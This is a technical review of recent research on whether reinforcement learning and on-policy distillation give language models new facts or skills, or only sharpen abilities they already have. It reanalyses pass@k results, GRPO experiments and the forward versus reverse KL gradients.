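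GRPO can only reinforce correct answers that the model produces during training. A model that gave no correct answer to a question in 128 samples may still produce one, because it attempted each question five times in each of eight passes, or 40 times in total. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, it has a 28% chance of failing in all 128 samples and a 33% chance of succeeding at least once in 40 attempts. Its success rate can also rise during training as it gets better at recall in general. The average reward on these questions did start near zero and rise steadily.

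GRPO's formula may explain why the model learned more from hard questions than from easy ones. When one attempt in five is correct, that attempt receives an advantage of +2, but when four are correct, each receives only +0.5. If the model nearly always answers a question correctly, most of its groups contain only correct attempts and therefore produce no gradient.

It would therefore be wrong to call these facts unknown. After 128 failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is still 2.3%, over 200 times the rate for a blind guess at Oskelby's code. Some questions may also be in this group because the judging model kept rejecting correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. Yang and colleagues say the count measures how readily the model produces a fact, but cannot prove whether the model has stored it.

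### Training on rare facts and testing on common ones

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, estimated which facts had appeared in a model's pretraining data by counting how often the subject and answer of each of 5,000 PopQA questions appear close together in Dolma, a large open collection of pretraining text. They trained Qwen3-8B on 731 questions with a count of zero and tested it on 208 with a count above 100. The model had failed each of these questions three times in a row. The two sets also covered different relations, such as directors and authors in training and composers and capitals in the test.

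RL raised accuracy on the test questions from 0% to 10.1%, while SFT on the same training questions raised it to 0.96%. For a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 7.05% and 0.64%. Zhang and colleagues then varied the training method for the smaller model while keeping the questions and other settings fixed:

| Training method | Source of the training answers | Test accuracy | Correct, of 208 |
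|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Dataset | 0.96% | 2 |
| Rejection sampling | Starting model, sampled once | 2.40% | 5 |
| GRPO | Starting model, sampled once | 3.37% | 7 |
| GRPO | Model at the start of each pass | 7.69% | 16 |
| Rejection sampling | Current model, every batch | 9.62% | 20 |
| GRPO | Current model, every batch | 10.1% | 21 |

Most of the gap between SFT and RL therefore came from repeatedly sampling the current model. Unlike rejection sampling, GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong answers, but this added just one correct answer. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, repeated rejection sampling fell well short of RL, which they attribute to its lack of feedback from wrong answers. However, they refreshed the samples only once per pass, so their rejection sampling used older answers. Zhang's test is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for GRPO's advantage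 over repeated rejection sampling runs from −3.9 to +4.8 points, which doesn't rule out a useful contribution from wrong answers.

The comparison between methods is more informative than the rise from zero, because the researchers chose questions the model had just failed. A question the model answers correctly 10% of the time would still be selected 73% of the time. The reward also gave full credit if an acceptable answer appeared anywhere in the response, so a model could score higher by naming several candidates. If the final test used the same rule, some of the 21 correct answers may have come from responses that did this.

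### Recall by way of related facts

Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model getting better at navigating knowledge it already stores. When asked what the medical code 57.95 means, a model without reasoning training may immediately name the wrong procedure. A reasoning model can work down the classification from the chapter to the codes between 57.0 and 57.99, and then to 57.95, the replacement of a urinary catheter.

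They tested this explanation by putting the search procedure in the prompt. For multiple-choice questions about medical codes, the prompt told the model to recall the code's category and place in the classification, assess each option and then choose. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 54% to 72%, and its gap to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 shrank from 24 points to 7.5. On PopQA, a similar prompt closed an 8-point gap. Neither prompt supplied the missing facts, so much of the knowledge must already have been in DeepSeek-V3. The comparison does not isolate the effect of RL, because the two models' training also differed in other ways.

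The structured prompt also makes the model write more before it answers, and extra text can help even when it is meaningless. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On a corrected subset of SimpleQA, accuracy was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with the repeated phrase and 27.9% with ordinary reasoning. The model apparently uses the additional tokens for computation that does not depend on their meaning. Adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens gave no further benefit.

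Related facts also helped. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning turned off. The model then found more correct answers than it did with meaningless text of the same length. In one example, it failed to name the tenth king of Nepal when asked directly, but succeeded when it had a list of the first nine. Reasoning still outperformed direct answers with 100 samples per question, so counting direct answers can understate what a model has stored.

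False facts in the reasoning have the opposite effect. On the same SimpleQA subset, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact the researchers checked in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions exaggerate this difference because they produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

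The models in Yang and colleagues' experiment wrote only the answer, so their gains cannot have come from writing out related facts first. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found signs of more direct recall even in a model that could reason before answering. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA, rewarding correct answers. The model's reasoning on that dataset grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average and did not look noticeably better. In many cases, the trained model named the correct answer sooner.

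Their results also depend heavily on the measure. On Natural Questions, exact matches tripled from 6.0% to 18.2%. When another model first extracted the answer from any surrounding words, accuracy rose only from 30.7% to 34.9%, so most of the first improvement came from better formatting. On TriviaQA itself, accuracy by the second measure rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. SFT on the starting model's own correct reasoning raised it only to 63.8%, which is consistent with Zhang's comparison of stale and fresh samples.

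Training a model to copy another model's reasoning does not seem to transfer the same ability to recall facts. On direct questions about medical codes, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's written answers scored 37.5%, compared with 22.1% for the pretrained model, 37.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version and 48.2% for a reasoning version. Zhang and colleagues read 40 of the distilled model's wrong answers and found that in 80% of them, the model used self-correcting phrases such as "wait" but never really gave up its first idea. The versions were trained on different data, so distillation alone may not explain the weak score.

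### Whether the training facts were new

Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both conclude that RL improves access to knowledge without adding any. This is reasonable for the test facts, which were not in the training questions. Their tests don't support the same conclusion about the training facts, because testing a model on other facts cannot show whether it memorised the answers that earned rewards.

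The rising reward on questions with no correct sample could mean that the model recalled stored facts, as Yang and colleagues believe, or that it guessed some answers by luck and then memorised them. If Oskelby's flag has one of ten colours and the base model gives each the same probability, a group of five attempts has a 41% chance of including the right colour, and 40 attempts have a 98.5% chance. Once the right colour appears, GRPO makes it more likely, and the model learns a fact it did not have. The small networks that memorised one random value out of ten from a right-or-wrong reward learned this way. RL can therefore teach a model an arbitrary fact if there are few possible answers.

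Some of Zhang's 731 training questions are similar to this example, since 161 ask for the genre of a work and a common genre will often be right. It is also uncertain whether the other facts were new to the model, because Dolma is not Qwen3's training data and a fact can appear in text without its subject and answer being close together. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their counts are only a proxy. Both GRPO and rejection sampling need correct answers, so the model must have known or guessed the answers to some of these supposedly unseen questions.

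Invented facts would give a clearer test, especially if the experimenters varied the number of possible answers. If RL teaches facts by rewarding lucky guesses, it should succeed when there are ten possible answers and almost always fail when there are 10,000.

### Adding the correct answer to RL

Hou, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, tried to teach facts from documents directly. One of their two collections contained 776 documents with information that Qwen3-4B did not appear to know. Training began with SFT on simple questions about the documents, and the experiment then compared different methods for the final stage. They report the average accuracy over questions about single facts, questions that combine several facts, and questions that require inference:

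| Final stage of training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 4.3% |
| GRPO | 1.8% |
| SFT | 14.1% |
| LUFFY, an earlier method that adds correct answers to RL | 20.4% |
| Golden-GRPO, the new method | 35.1% |

The model trained with plain GRPO scored below the untrained model. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a learning signal when every attempt fails, but that would explain only why the model didn't improve, not why it got worse. The decline may have come from their reward, which also gave points for the right format and for sharing words with the reference answer. Training on a group of wrong answers could therefore still change the model, but in ways that had little to do with the facts.

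LUFFY adds a correct answer to each group of attempts but multiplies that answer's update by a ratio that is small when the model gives the answer a low probability. Ordinary RL fails to learn the Oskelby code for much the same reason. Golden-GRPO removes the ratio and uses the SFT gradient for the correct answer, multiplied by its advantage. With eight attempts and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the advantage is $(8-k)/9$ when $k$ attempts succeed. The supplied answer's update is therefore largest when all eight attempts fail, with an advantage of 8/9, and falls to zero once the model always succeeds.

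Golden-GRPO takes its new facts from supervised text, so its success does not show that a reward alone can teach them. Combining supervised text with a reward may still help a model use what it learns. On questions that required inference, Golden-GRPO scored 31.7%, compared with 9.3% for SFT on the same material. The size of the benefit depends on the model. On a second collection, with documents rewritten to contain false facts, Golden-GRPO beat Self-Tuning, an earlier method based on SFT, by 19 points with Qwen3-4B but only 3 with Llama 3.2 3B.

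## Whether reinforcement learning creates new skills

RL can hardly teach an arbitrary fact, because the model has to guess the fact before it can be rewarded. A skill may be easier to teach, because a model that can already perform each step of a procedure may find the right combination by chance during training, and rewarding it can then make the model use it reliably. RL can clearly create skills outside language models, since Go programs have used it to find strategies that nobody taught them. For language models, many researchers believe that RL only "sharpens" the model by concentrating probability on answers it could already produce.

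### The case for sharpening

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ samples, the problem is within its ability.
2. When $k$ is large, an RL-trained model solves nothing that its base model misses.
3. RL therefore adds no ability.

The main evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared RL-trained models with their base models at up to 1,024 samples per problem. For mathematics, it tested Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, in the versions Zeng and colleagues trained with GRPO, on six benchmarks from GSM8K to AIME 2024. It also tested two models known for strong AIME results, as well as models for programming and questions about images. Each base model received the same prompt as its trained version, without worked examples.

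With one sample per problem, the RL-trained models did better. As the number of samples grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 samples. The two RL-trained models chosen for their AIME results started nearly 30 points ahead, but they also lost their lead as the number of samples grew. During training, the share of problems solved with one sample (pass@1) rose, while the share solved at least once in 256 samples (pass@256) fell. The base models also gave fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote.

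A small example shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem in 50% of attempts and a hard one in 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%. With 256 samples, the base model almost always solves both problems, but the trained model has only a 23% chance of solving the hard one. Average pass@256 therefore falls from 99.7% to 61%.

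Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, looked for this pattern problem by problem. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on MATH and drew 256 responses to each problem before and after training. On training problems that the 1.5-billion-weight model had first solved in 65 to 128 of its 256 responses, the success rate rose by 36.6 points. On problems it had solved one to four times, the rate rose by only 0.6 points. They attribute this to GRPO's all-fail groups. When every sampled response to a hard problem fails, that problem gives no gradient, but the easier problems in the same batch still change the weights, which can make success on the hard one even less likely.

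Kim and colleagues conclude that RL sacrifices the hardest problems, but their evidence for an actual loss is weak. The success rate rose on the problems that the untrained model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts, which is at most 1.6% of the time. Among the test problems in that group, 16.7% had no correct responses after training, but many would also have had none if the researchers had sampled the untrained model again. A problem with a true success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of yielding no correct response in 256 attempts. Averaged over true rates of one, two, three and four in 256, the chance is 14%.

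Verma (2026) offers a later but even weaker confirmation in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's handbook that compares Qwen3-14B's performance on 30 mathematics problems before and after 200 steps of RL. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The fall in pass@64 is a difference of one problem, since the base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19.

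The trained model solved none of the ten problems the base model had missed, which is more informative. But ten failures are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with RL making up to a quarter of such problems solvable. Verma calls the result decisive for this setup and cancelled a longer training run because of it, while acknowledging that a different training recipe might expand what the model can do.

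### Right answers from wrong reasoning

One correct answer among many samples is weak evidence of ability if the model could have guessed it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model did so for five of six problems, excluding an ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six.

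Luck therefore seems unlikely to explain the crossing on GSM8K, but the AIME check covers too few problems to be reliable. The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming, where a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests by chance.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a sample as correct only if its reasoning was also sound, and found that RL's advantage then persisted at large $k$. This conflicts with the hand-checked AIME results, but those cover only six or seven problems, too few to outweigh it. The crossing on difficult mathematics may partly depend on giving full credit for answers with faulty reasoning.

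Correct solutions also differ in how much a model can learn from them. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.5-billion-weight base model on up to eight of its own correct responses per problem, and its test accuracy barely changed, from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they used the RL-trained model's responses instead, accuracy reached 74.2%, close to the RL-trained model's 74.8%. They infer that RL produced responses of a quality absent from the base model's output.

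The experiment shows that RL changed more than the share of correct answers, but "absent" is probably too strong. The researchers filtered the base model's responses only by their final answers, so good solutions may have been present but too rare to appear often among the eight. Selecting the base model's best-reasoned solutions, rather than any eight correct ones, would help show whether good solutions were rare or absent.

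Whether reinforcement learning creates new skills also depends on what counts as ability. A model that writes one valid proof in 1,000 attempts, and cannot tell it from the other 999, cannot prove the theorem in any useful sense. If a program can check each attempt, however, the user still gets the proof, and it just takes more computation. Pass@k is a suitable measure when there is a checker, but the sharpening argument applies pass@k results to cases without one.

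### What the crossing curves leave open

An average curve cannot show that an RL-trained model solves nothing new. If a base model solves 90 problems out of 100 and the trained model solves 85, those 85 could still include some that the base model missed. Yue and colleagues looked at success rates on individual problems and concluded that the trained models did not solve new problems to any meaningful extent, but easy benchmarks leave few new problems to solve. For instance, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already solves 95.4% of MATH-500 with 256 samples. That leaves only 23 problems on which training could show a new ability.

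The result of Yue and colleagues is stronger in one respect because of how they sampled. They used top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. A base model sampled this way cannot produce a solution that needs a discarded token, however many attempts it gets, but the base models overtook the trained ones even with this limit.

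The larger weakness is in generalizing from these training runs to RL as a whole. Zeng and colleagues had trained each model on only about 8,000 problems, and such a short run may end before the model solves any problem that requires a new method. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms and got similar results from all of them, so changing the update rule does not seem to help much. They limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest longer training, better exploration and tasks with several rounds of interaction. Later experiments have tried most of these.

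### Tools and multi-turn tasks

A model that uses tools can learn something partway through an attempt and act on it. On questions that needed two linked searches, Zhai and colleagues found that the model could solve 81 of 100 after RL and 77 before, a small difference that could be due to chance. With one sample, the base model was slightly ahead, at 36.3% against 33.5%, but the RL-trained model passed it at about four samples and had its widest lead at 64. This reverses the usual pattern, in which the RL-trained model leads at first and the base model overtakes it as the number of samples grows.

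More varied attempts could produce the same shape without any new ability. The trained model averaged 45.5 different search sequences per question, compared with 40.1 for the base model. Raising the sampling temperature can have a similar effect, as Chen and colleagues found with Codex. Zhai and colleagues sampled both models at a temperature of 0.7 and left other temperatures to future work, so a slightly higher setting might have closed the four-question gap.

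Their comparison with SFT provides stronger evidence. They fine-tuned another copy of the model on expert demonstrations for the same 200 training questions. It solved only 73 of the test questions, and its average number of different search sequences fell to 14.7, whereas RL had preserved the variety of the model's strategies on these questions. The RL-trained model solved nine questions that the SFT model missed, and missed one that the SFT model solved. If each model were equally likely to be the one that solved each of these ten questions, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

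The best evidence that RL expands what a model can do comes from longer tasks. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights on four kinds of task: crossing a grid of ice and holes (FrozenLake), revising a program after seeing test results (DeepCoder-MT), calling software functions (BFCL) and querying a database (InterCode-SQL). The RL-trained models stayed ahead of their base models at up to 128 attempts. The result held for two other RL algorithms, two other model families and a benchmark of command-line work.

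The advantage depended on how many turns the model could take. With eight attempts per task, the 4-billion-weight model had these success rates:

| Task | Base, a quarter of the turns | RL, a quarter of the turns | Base, all turns | RL, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| BFCL | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
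| InterCode-SQL | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

With a quarter of the turns, both models were still well below the best possible score, so the tasks that are impossible in that many turns do not explain why the lead disappeared. Zhu and colleagues then gave the base and RL-trained models identical situations and compared their next moves. The RL-trained model made the better move in only 46.8% of situations in DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% in FrozenLake. Immediately after an error, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. When both models continued from the same error in FrozenLake, the RL-trained model finished successfully 51.3% of the time and the base model 38.6%.

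RL made the model better at recovering and continuing but did not improve its typical action. The base model assigned the trained model's individual actions nearly as much probability as its own. But the small differences added up over a whole run, and the trained model assigned its own successful runs about $e^{228}$ times the probability that the base model did. That factor greatly overstates the difference in ability, because many runs can complete the same task and the base model needs to produce only one of them.

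The sampling settings favour RL. Zhu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p sampling at 0.9, which discards up to a tenth of the probability at every token. If the base model's useful but unlikely moves were in that tenth, no number of attempts would have revealed them. Sampling the base model without the cut-off, and at several temperatures, would be a fairer comparison. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because the results are consistent across tasks and algorithms.

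*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) makes a stronger claim, though it is based on fewer attempts by the base model. Databricks trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, to search document collections and answer from what it found. On a task that required writing reports from biomedical papers, the model's best score in two attempts after three rounds of RL was higher than the base model's best score in 16. Databricks takes this as evidence that the trained model could solve problems in two attempts that the base model had failed to solve in 16.

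The scores do not quite support that conclusion. Reports earned partial credit for each key point they covered, so a higher best score can mean that the reports were more complete, not that the model solved new problems. The comparison with the base model also stops at 16 attempts, whereas the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up.

A second experiment in *KARL* tracked individual questions. Of those that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model solved 37.2% in some attempts but not all. The developers had removed these questions from the training set, so the model had not memorised their answers. But 16 failures are weak evidence that the base model could not solve a question. A model with a 5% chance of solving a question on each attempt fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time, and has a 56% chance of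 solving it at least once in 16 new attempts. Some of the improvement would therefore have occurred without any training.

### Training earlier, longer or with a curriculum

Most RL runs start from a model that has finished pretraining, and often SFT as well. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested whether the starting point matters. They pretrained a 1-billion-weight model on 50 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics, saved copies along the way, and trained each copy in several ways, including RL alone and SFT followed by RL.

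Direct RL on a model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose. When RL followed SFT, pass@1 still rose but pass@32 fell slightly, which is the usual sharpening pattern. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen solutions to the same questions during SFT, so it had little left to discover during RL. They describe the effect of direct RL as expansion and attribute sharpening to the preceding SFT.

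Another possible explanation is that the curves cross beyond 32 samples, where Bansal and colleagues stop, so they cannot tell expansion from a later crossing. A model with a 2% success rate on every problem would have a pass@32 of only 48%, so 32 samples are too few to show what it can occasionally do. A model that has had SFT starts much higher, and its curve would cross the RL-trained model's sooner. Some runs from the earliest copies failed to improve, and the reported figures exclude them.

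Their other results suggest that RL relied heavily on pretraining. Direct RL did less well on the harder MATH problems, and adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining increased the gain from RL far more than making the model four times as large. Written solutions could also supply something that the model's own attempts did not. SFT beat RL at pass@8 and pass@32 when it used all the roughly 23 solutions available for each problem instead of one.

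Verma's cancelled run would have tested longer training. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for far more steps than usual, on a wider variety of tasks. They also periodically replaced the frozen reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained, so the drift penalty no longer pulled it towards its starting point. They report that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed to solve in every attempt they sampled, and that the gains grew with training time. Wu and colleagues, whose analysis also includes prolonged training, found that a model generally loses access to more correct answers through RL than it gains. Both findings can be true if the gains are concentrated in a few kinds of task.

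A curriculum is meant to supply the successful attempts that hard problems lack. In each round, Cai and colleagues draw 256 samples per training problem to find the problems that the model rarely or never solves. They fine-tune the model on teacher-written solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, then apply GRPO to problems in a selected range of difficulty. After three rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points above the base models across five models and three benchmarks, compared with 0.5 points below after ordinary RL. Counting each problem once per model, the base models failed 538 problems. After the curriculum, the models could solve 226 of these but could no longer solve 38 that the base models had solved.

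These gains are hard to credit to RL, because Cai and colleagues did not test the effect of training on the teacher's solutions alone. A few dozen worked examples can change how a model approaches every problem, for example by teaching it to check its work halfway through, as the teacher's instructions required.

The base scores are also suspiciously low. A DeepSeek reasoning model scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one sample and 16.7% with 256, although DeepSeek reported 86% for the same model with one sample. If the test cut off long answers, training could have raised the scores by making the answers shorter. The same problem affects the results that favour ordinary RL. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary RL beat the base model at 256 samples on all three benchmarks and beat the curriculum on two.

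### Composing known functions

It is hard to tell from mathematics benchmarks whether RL creates new skills, because nobody knows exactly which methods were in a model's pretraining data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by using invented functions on strings of letters. They first taught a model the functions one at a time, then used RL to train it on nested pairs. The trained model could also handle combinations it had not been trained on, including nestings of more than two functions. Next-token training on the same problems did not have this effect.

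Suppose the function *blick* reverses a word and *dorp* repeats its last letter. The model has learned both functions but has never seen them together. To work out blick(dorp(lamp)), it must first apply *dorp* to get "lampp" and then reverse the result to get "ppmal". If the model has trained on other nested pairs, a correct answer means it has learned a rule for nesting, since it cannot have memorised this combination.

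The chance of success can be written out. Let $a$ be the probability that the model applies a single function correctly, and $h$ the probability that it passes an intermediate result to the next function instead of guessing the final answer at once. If guesses never succeed, the success rate for $d$ nested functions is

$$p_d = a^d\,h^{d-1}$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.95 throughout, and RL raises $h$ from 0.02 to 0.95:

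| Nested functions | Success rate before RL | Pass@256 before RL | Success rate after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8% | 99% | 86% |
| 3 | 0.034% | 8.4% | 77% |
| 4 | 0.00065% | 0.17% | 70% |

With a budget of 256 samples, the base model can easily handle two nested functions, so the improvement there looks like sharpening. Four nested functions are beyond it, which makes the trained model's 70% success rate look like a new skill. Yet the training changed only one number, which is why Zhai and colleagues can say both that RL merely reweighted strategies the base model already had and that it expanded what the model could do.

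If a skill is a procedure that carries over to new cases, the trained model has gained one, because it can now solve nestings it never practised and could not previously solve in any realistic number of attempts. The skill was already latent if having its parts is enough, since the base model could apply each function and occasionally passed a result along. An experimenter could decide between these two views in a particular case by prompting the base model to work from the inside outwards and write down every intermediate result. If that raised $h$ to 0.95 without any training, the model already had the method and only needed an instruction to use it. If the prompt failed, the case that RL taught the method would be much stronger.

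The formula may also explain why the experiments disagree. When a solution depends on one or two unlikely choices, a base model can catch up within a few hundred samples, as it did on most of the mathematics benchmarks. It falls behind at any practical number of samples when a solution depends on many unlikely choices, as in the long tasks that Zhu and colleagues used. Recent machine-found proofs of long-open problems do not settle whether RL creates new skills, because the models' developers have not published how often the same models would have found the proofs before RL with the same number of attempts.

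## What a student model learns from a teacher

In RL, a reward can only reinforce something the model has already written. A teacher model also assigns probabilities to answers the student would almost never write, so distillation might teach facts as well as skills. Experiments from 2026 give conflicting results on whether it does. Much of the conflict comes from the choice of loss, especially the direction of the KL divergence.

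### Lookup tables and trees

A student's benchmark score can rise because the student has learned new facts or because it uses old ones better. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) separates the two with an invented form of arithmetic. The facts are the entries in 25 lookup tables, each of which assigns a random digit to every pair of digits. To combine 1234 and 5678 with table 3, a model looks up 1 and 5, then 2 and 6, and so on, and gets 9025. Because the entries are random, a model can't work out one from the others and has to memorise all 100 in each table.

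The skill is combining several of these operations. In a chain, each step combines the latest result with a new number, as in $((a\circ_1 b)\circ_2 c)\circ_3 d$, where $\circ_1$ means "look up in table 1". In a branching tree such as $(a\circ_1 b)\circ_3(c\circ_2 d)$, the model must finish one branch, work on another, then return to the earlier result. The test problems had seven steps, and the models wrote out every step.

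Tang and Yang taught four models, with 0.6 billion to 7 billion weights, 20 of the tables and how to solve chains. These students knew the 20 tables but almost never solved a tree or correctly answered a question about the other five tables. One copy of each student then learned the five missing tables to become its fact teacher, and another learned to solve trees with the 20 familiar tables to become its skill teacher. The teachers got nearly every question right on the material they had learned.

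The students then trained on their own rollouts with reverse KL, the usual form of on-policy distillation. Students of the skill teacher solved an average of 79.1% of trees whose shapes neither they nor the teacher had trained on. Students taught by an unchanged copy of themselves solved only 0.7%, so extra practice does not explain the gain. Students of the fact teacher answered 13.1% of questions about the new tables and 0.5% of seven-step chains that used only those tables. Allowing 32 attempts raised these figures to just 15.7% and 2.6%.

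To find the cause, Tang and Yang varied the KL direction and the source of the training text separately for two of the models. The table shows accuracy on questions about the new tables:

| Student | Reverse KL, student's text | Forward KL, student's text | Forward KL, teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.95% | 54.10% | 54.05% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.95% | 94.10% | 93.00% |

Switching to forward KL helped the student learn facts much better, regardless of who wrote the text. The design of the tables may partly explain why the source of the text didn't matter. Each digit has its own lookup, so the teacher can still give the right second digit after a wrong first one. By contrast, the teacher memorised only one sequence for the Oskelby code, and a student that starts with "2" has already departed from it.

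Skill showed the opposite pattern, depending on the source of the training text but hardly at all on the direction of the KL divergence. When trained on the student's own text, Qwen3-4B solved 76.8% of unseen trees with reverse KL and 76.4% with forward KL. With forward KL, training on the student's text instead of the teacher's raised the typical probability of a complete correct solution from about 23% to 45%. Training on its own mistakes seems to help a student that has to carry out many steps in a row.

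### Why reverse KL barely teaches an unknown answer

The gradients explain why the direction matters. Training changes the student's probabilities through its logits. For a token $a$, the gradients of the two losses with respect to its logit $z_a$ are

$$\text{forward: } \pi_\theta(a)-\pi_T(a) \qquad \text{reverse: } \pi_\theta(a)\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_T(a)}-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)\right]$$

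The reverse gradient contains the student's own probability for the token as a factor, and the forward gradient does not. Suppose the teacher gives the correct digit a probability $q$, the student gives it $p$, and each spreads the rest evenly over the other nine digits. The upward pull on the correct digit's logit is then

$$\text{forward: } q-p \qquad \text{reverse: } p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{q}{1-q}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

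For a teacher with $q=0.99$, this gives:

| Student's probability for the correct digit | Pull under forward KL | Pull under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.00002 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.15 |

The student fails to learn the fact because the gradient towards the correct digit is tiny. Its nine wrong digits give it a large loss, but they are all equally bad, so only moving probability to the correct digit would lower the loss. Tang and Yang instead attribute the failure to an almost zero penalty for leaving out an answer the student considers very unlikely. That isn't quite right, because the reverse-KL loss in the first row is 4.6, higher than the 3.8 at a probability of 0.1. They also observed that the loss stayed above zero throughout training with the fact teacher.

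RL's policy gradient is weak for the same reason. In a note, Thinking Machines similarly describes SFT as adding support for new tokens and reverse KL as choosing among tokens the student already considers. It therefore used ordinary fine-tuning to teach a model about company documents and on-policy distillation only to restore other behaviour.

Reverse KL has the stronger pull once the student gives the correct digit a probability above about 0.16, so it is good at turning a plausible answer into the student's usual one. This fits the skill results if a student that can already do every lookup gives the correct next step of a tree a reasonable probability.

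It is less clear how well the calculation fits the lookup tables. A student that doesn't know an entry should give each digit a probability of about 0.1. At that probability, the two pulls differ by less than half. The gap becomes large only when the student is confident of a wrong digit. That could easily happen during training, because learning one entry also changes the student's predictions for similar ones. Forward KL would correct such an error much faster than reverse KL.

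### How many facts the students missed

The title of Tang and Yang's paper overstates the failure. An answer counts as correct only if all four digits are right, so a student can know most of a table and still fail most questions. If Qwen3-4B's errors were spread evenly over the tables, its score of 10.95% would mean it got 57.5% of the individual digits right, since $0.575^4\approx0.11$. Gemma's score of 32.95% would mean it got 76% of them right, while random guessing would get 10%. The true shares would be lower if the students had learned some tables much better than others, but in one example printed in the paper, the student wrote 0135 where the answer was 8135, which also suggests partial knowledge.

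The chains are even harder, because seven steps require 28 correct lookups. A student that knew 90% of the entries would get all 28 right only 5% of the time. The tree problems avoid this difficulty because they use only tables that the students already knew.

The training settings may also have limited how well the students learned facts. Both teachers and students trained LoRA adapters, but the teachers used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and the distilled students used $3\times10^{-6}$, about 33 times lower. Even with forward KL, Qwen3-4B missed almost half the questions about tables that its teacher had learned completely. The comparison between KL directions is fair because all the distilled students used the same rate, but stronger or longer training might narrow the gap.

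Mixing the two directions gave uneven results for Qwen3-4B, always on the student's own text:

| Loss | Questions about new tables | Unseen trees |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 10.9% | 76.8% |
| Forward KL | 54.1% | 76.4% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 9.1% | 70.6% |
| EOPD | 13.7% | 78.7% |
| ToDi | 64.3% | 86.4% |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both models with their average. Its formula treats them symmetrically, but its gradient contains the student's probability as a factor, so with the teacher at 0.99 and the student at 0.1, it pulls the correct digit up with a strength of only 0.11. EOPD adds forward KL only where the teacher is uncertain, which leaves it out for the digits of a new fact, because the teacher is certain about them and the student doesn't know them. ToDi sets the balance separately for each token in the vocabulary, giving more weight to forward KL when the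 teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. It had the best results for both facts and skill.

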